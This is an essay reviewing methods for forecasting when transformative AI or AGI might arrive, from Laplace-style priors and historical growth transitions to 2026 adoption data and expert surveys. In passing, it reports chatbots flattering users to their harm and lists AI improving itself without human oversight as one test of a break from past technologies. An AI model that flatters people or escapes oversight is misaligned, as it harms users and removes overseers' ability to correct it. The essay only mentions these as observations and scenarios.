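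An old answer is the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that, after n failures in a row, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(n + 2). After 64 years of failure, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejects this because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, which nobody should have expected.

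His replacement is

chance of success next year = 1 / (N + n/v)

where 1/N is the chance in the first year, n is the number of failures so far, and v controls how much each failure lowers the estimate. He mostly sets v at 1. With N = 300 and 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, and the chance by 2036 is 4.2%.

Nearly everything depends on N. Davidson looked for it in four reference classes:

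| Past cases | Chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of a serious scientific field | 1/3,000 to 1/50 |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 |

He gave the most weight to the scientific goals and the least to the conjectures, and used his judgement to choose about 1/300. Choosing 1/1,000 would have given a probability of 1.5% by 2036, and 1/100 would have given 8.9%.

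The 1/130 figure comes from another way of counting the two transitions. Davidson assumed that the chance of a transformative development in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. A constant chance of 1/130 a year amounts to 54% over a century, nearly twice the result from counting doublings. He used the 1/130 figure only as an upper limit, since AGI is just one of the things that might transform society.

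The unit of time also matters inside Davidson's model. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and every year since then counts equally as a failed attempt, the chance of AGI by 2036 drops from 4.2% to 0.22%. But far fewer people were inventing things in 3000 BC than today. When Davidson weighted the years by world population, economic growth or growth in French income per person, the chance was between 2.7% and 3.1%.

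He also tried measuring attempts by research effort instead of years, counting each 1% rise in the total research done so far as one attempt. Because the field is growing quickly, the years to 2036 contain many attempts, and the chance rises to 8%. Counting growth in computing power raises it to 15%. His overall estimate gave equal starting weight to years, research and computing, and set aside a tenth for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The result was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a plausible range for 2036 of 1% to 18%. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025, the figure for 2036 falls to 4.6%.

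People who say that researchers have been promising human-level AI since the 1950s have a good argument against confidence that it will arrive very soon, but a poor one for dismissing it. This holds for most choices of inputs. With N at 300, for example, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Anyone whose estimate is far below 5% must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take many centuries.

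A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the model, objected that AI research never had a clear "first trial" and called the approach useless. The reply was that the first-trial probability and the reference classes behind it largely determine the forecast. This is true, but it means the mathematics adds little to the judgement Davidson used to set that probability at 1/300.

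The approach is also less useful now than it was in 2021. Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about what AI systems can do, and he says a prior of this kind is not very useful when the excluded evidence is highly reliable and informative. That evidence was thin in 2021, but by 2026 some AI companies' own systems were writing most of their code. A forecaster who leaves this out ignores the most relevant information available.

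### The burden of proof

Many people think a transition this century is too wild a claim to accept without extraordinary evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tries to find the reasoning behind this reaction. He suggests that people usually have in mind some simple comparison that makes the claim look very unlikely. For example, a founder who says her company will be the next Google has to explain how it differs from all the others whose founders said the same.

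In 2021 Holden Karnofsky put the chance of AI that could automate scientific and technological progress at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. He then asked which simple comparisons made these odds look too high.

The harshest objection starts from the number of centuries humans have existed, which is between 500 and 50,000, depending on who qualifies as human. If our future is as long as our past, the chance that any particular century is the most important one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky answers that our century is plainly unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and programmable computers are less than a century old. If humanity has a 10% chance of founding a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 10,000 years, an average century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive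 one. He had put this century's chance at 15% to 30%, so he accepts that he still has to explain a roughly hundredfold gap.

Another objection is that if AI were about to transform the economy, economic growth should already be speeding up, and it isn't. Karnofsky finds this reasonable and says it makes him especially doubtful of dates before 2036. For later dates, he points to the longer record of acceleration, including Roodman's projection of 2047. That reply is weaker than it looks, because the earlier acceleration depended on extra output leading to more people, and AI has not yet restored that link.

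How heavy is the burden, then? By Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies the starting odds by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Karnofsky's two thirds is odds of 2 to 1:

| Starting point | Probability | Evidence must be likelier by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.07% | 3,000 |
| Davidson's estimate for 2100 | 20% | 8 |
| Doublings of world output | 28% | 5 |

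The comparison is rough because the rows cover slightly different periods and events. Rapid progress in AI could reasonably be eight times more likely in a world where transformative AI arrives this century than in one where it doesn't, but almost nothing we could learn about a young technology would justify a factor of 3,000. Someone who counts calendar years will therefore stay unconvinced almost regardless of what AI does, which is another reason not to count that way.

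Karnofsky's argument removes a reason to dismiss transformative AI. It provides no positive evidence that AI will be transformative, and he doesn't claim that it does.

### What AI is a case of

Counting transitions assumes that AI might start one. Most economists would class AI as a general-purpose technology. Four of the 24 such technologies on Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list, or one in six, belong to the beginning of a transition. But those four produced only two transitions, so the rate is one in twelve if we count transitions instead of technologies.

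ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* implies an even lower estimate. It describes AI as a further step in ninety years of computing, doubts that it will match electricity's effect on society, and argues that even matching the internet's effect between 1995 and 2020 would be very hard. It says that going online changed most people's lives far more than going from Google searches to AI prompts. That comparison is fair for chatbots but does not help much with AI that could do a whole job, since no earlier general-purpose technology could replace workers across most of the economy. Davidson similarly admits that his own class of transformative technologies may contain no case as large as AGI.

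Railways, steam-powered machinery and late-twentieth-century computing all raised hopes and fears as far-reaching as those about AI (IMF, 2025). A sceptic might prefer to put AI in a different class, the revolutions that people predicted but that never happened. Steam and railways are odd examples of that class because they were part of a transition, and people in the 1830s were right to expect enormous changes, even if they were wrong about many of the details.

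The record of AI forecasting is also better than its reputation. A review that Karnofsky cites found one main period of inflated expectations about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which were programs for narrow commercial tasks. One period of inflated expectations is a reason for some caution, but less than a long series of false alarms would be.

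The claim that most predicted revolutions fail is an impression without a list of what people predicted, including the forgotten predictions that came true. Davidson suggested collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most and testing his method on them.

The estimate also depends on how computing is classified. If computing is an ordinary wave within the industrial era, the count stays at two transitions in 27 doublings and the chance of another in the next century stays at 28%. If it is already a third transition, the count is three in 27 and the chance rises to 40%, even though nothing about AI has changed. But the 40% is a forecast of something smaller, because counting computing as a transition means accepting that a transition can leave world growth at about 3% a year.

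The third possibility is that computing is a transition already under way. In that case, how often transitions begin matters less than how long one takes to show up in the data. Muehlhauser's worldwide measures turned upwards between about 1800 and 1880, or 40 to 120 years after the usual starting date for industry. The same delay after the first transistor would put the turn between 1987 and 2067, and about half of that period has passed. Suppose a forecaster once gave this view a 30% chance of being right, and thought that if it were, there was a 50% chance growth would have sped up by now. The lack of any acceleration in the eighty years since the transistor should have lowered the 30% to about 18%, which weakens the view but does not refute it.

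### How long the effects might take

Knowing exactly when AI will become capable wouldn't be enough to predict when growth will change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the delay between the two will be long because AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their paper, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades.

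"AI as Normal Technology" separates several steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using the products, and organisations slowly change how they work. Each step has its own speed limit. A hospital, for instance, can't use trial and error to find out which of an AI system's mistakes are fatal. The paper's main historical precedent is how slowly factories benefited from electricity.

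The forecast also depends on the choice of precedent. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good one but wants to give equal weight to two others: the long boom after the Second World War, which did not depend on radical new technology, and the computer boom of the 1990s, which ended disappointingly early. A forecaster who looks only at electrification will expect a delayed but large payoff, while the computer boom suggests that the payoff could arrive and then fade within about ten years.

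Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can predict a technology's social effects from the technology alone. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives two examples. Most observers did not foresee that flattering chatbots would harm some users, and the AI manipulation of elections that many had thought imminent had not materialised.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, reads Narayanan's comments as allowing for gradual progress over the next few decades towards AGI, or something very like it, that could take over much human work. On that reading, the normal-technology view differs from a forecast of transformative AI mostly on speed. The Industrial Revolution also took decades to change world growth, so AI could start slowly and still be a transition. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens makes a similar objection. She accepts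 that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies.

Others expect a much shorter delay because AI reaches people through networks and devices they already have, whereas electricity had to wait for new wires and factories. A company can try a new model on the day it comes out. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, and argues that each wave spread faster than the last, with AI the fastest so far.

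Unlike the electric motor, AI might also help to install itself. Much of the cost of new business software comes from connecting it to old databases, rewriting procedures and training staff. An agent that can write code and explain it could do a good part of this work.

### What firms did in 2026

Recent evidence allows a limited test of both sides. The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of firms will use AI in a little under five years. If it follows the S-shaped curve common for new technologies, that will take about three and a half years.

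That is quick by historical standards. Electric motors took about two decades to go from supplying under 5% of American factory power to supplying half. The two measures are not equivalent, though, because a firm can count as an AI user without changing how it works, whereas a factory had to buy and install motors.

*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This fits the idea that organisations need time to adapt. The figure could also miss real gains, since it measures how many firms saw an effect and not how large it was, and competition can lead firms to pass savings on to customers.

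AI should affect software most easily, because the work is digital and programmers adopted the tools early. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

By the bottleneck formula from the economics of automation, if programmers became 2.8 times as productive at coding and no better at anything else, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been a little over a third of the work. The rest would be deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. That share is believable, although more coding activity is not the same as more productive coding. The flat downloads suggest that people also have limited use for new apps.

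So far, people have gained access to AI about as fast as the optimists expected, and the benefits have lagged much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. The evidence for self-installation is weak outside the AI companies. Agents that could test, approve and sell software should have narrowed the gap between code written and software released, but it is still wide. However, all these figures are for tools that people have to supervise, so they are a poor guide to how fast firms would adopt AI that could do a job from start to finish. Adopting such a system would take less reorganisation than redesigning a job around a tool.

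### Current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) in 2047. Taking 2050 as the year by which half of the experts' 80% chance falls, the chance of agreement by then is roughly 40%.

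Under this definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition does not require any change in economic growth, so the panel could agree that AGI had arrived while the world economy was still growing at 3%.

These odds are far above Davidson's estimate of a 20% chance of something similar by 2100. Moving from 20% to 80% requires evidence that is sixteen times as likely if AGI is coming this century as if it isn't. Almost all of that evidence must come from AI itself, because the record of past transitions has hardly changed since 2021. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) adds that, judging by recent benchmark results, the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

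The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, relies on long-run history least of all. It forecasts milestones inside AI companies, such as a system that could replace all their programmers, and bases its dates largely on how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Going from 16 hours, about the longest METR can measure reliably, to a working year of 2,000 hours would take seven doublings, or about two and a half years at that pace.

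This is the same kind of reasoning as Hanson's or Roodman's, but it uses a few years of data about AI instead of thousands of years of data about people. The newer data are much better and bear directly on the question. But the trend is short, and a system that can finish a year-long programming task might still be unable to run a school or a building site.

Economists who forecast growth rely on history most. Acemoglu's low estimate assumes that firms will adopt AI at an ordinary pace, and Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario assumes that automation will continue as it has in the past. Both are compatible with AGI by 2050, because an economy could have the technology and still grow slowly while firms, regulators and customers adapted to it.

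Forecasts can also conflict when the definition changes. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers. Those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers gave a median date of about 2061, while those asked when every occupation would be fully automatable gave about 2138. It is difficult to see why the second should take another 77 years, so the answers probably reflect the wording as much as the researchers' views of the technology.

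### What would change these estimates

Davidson's prior would barely change with any evidence short of AGI itself. Another year without AGI lowers the yearly chance from 1 in 370 to 1 in 371. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are far more sensitive to new evidence. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every year instead of every four months, AI would take seven years instead of two and a half to reach tasks that take a person a working year.

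Makrehchi proposes five more general tests of whether AI is breaking with the pattern of earlier technologies. The tests are whether performance stops being predictable, whether AI improves itself without human oversight, whether harm outpaces regulation, whether computing power, energy and data stop being limits, and whether AI overwhelms labour markets and schools within months, before they can adapt.

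The test of predictability seems misguided. It treats smooth, predictable progress as a sign that AI is normal, but the AI Futures Project expects an upheaval because of that same pattern. Hyperbolic growth would also follow its formula closely until shortly before the date at which the formula gives infinite output. And regulators could fail to control harm from AI without any change in growth. The question about limits is more useful for forecasting growth, because an economy that still has to wait years for power stations can't expand tenfold in the meantime.

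The gap between activity and results may be the best thing for forecasters to watch. If software releases and downloads rise as fast as code, and the share of firms reporting higher profits follows the share using agents, AI will have started to overcome the bottlenecks that held back earlier technologies. The next sign would be output per hour accelerating in industries that only use AI, such as health care and construction, since a boom confined to chips and data centres could be a repeat of the 1990s boom. If agents spread to most large firms by 2030 and these measures still haven't moved, forecasters should put more weight on the decades-long delay, even if AI keeps passing harder tests.
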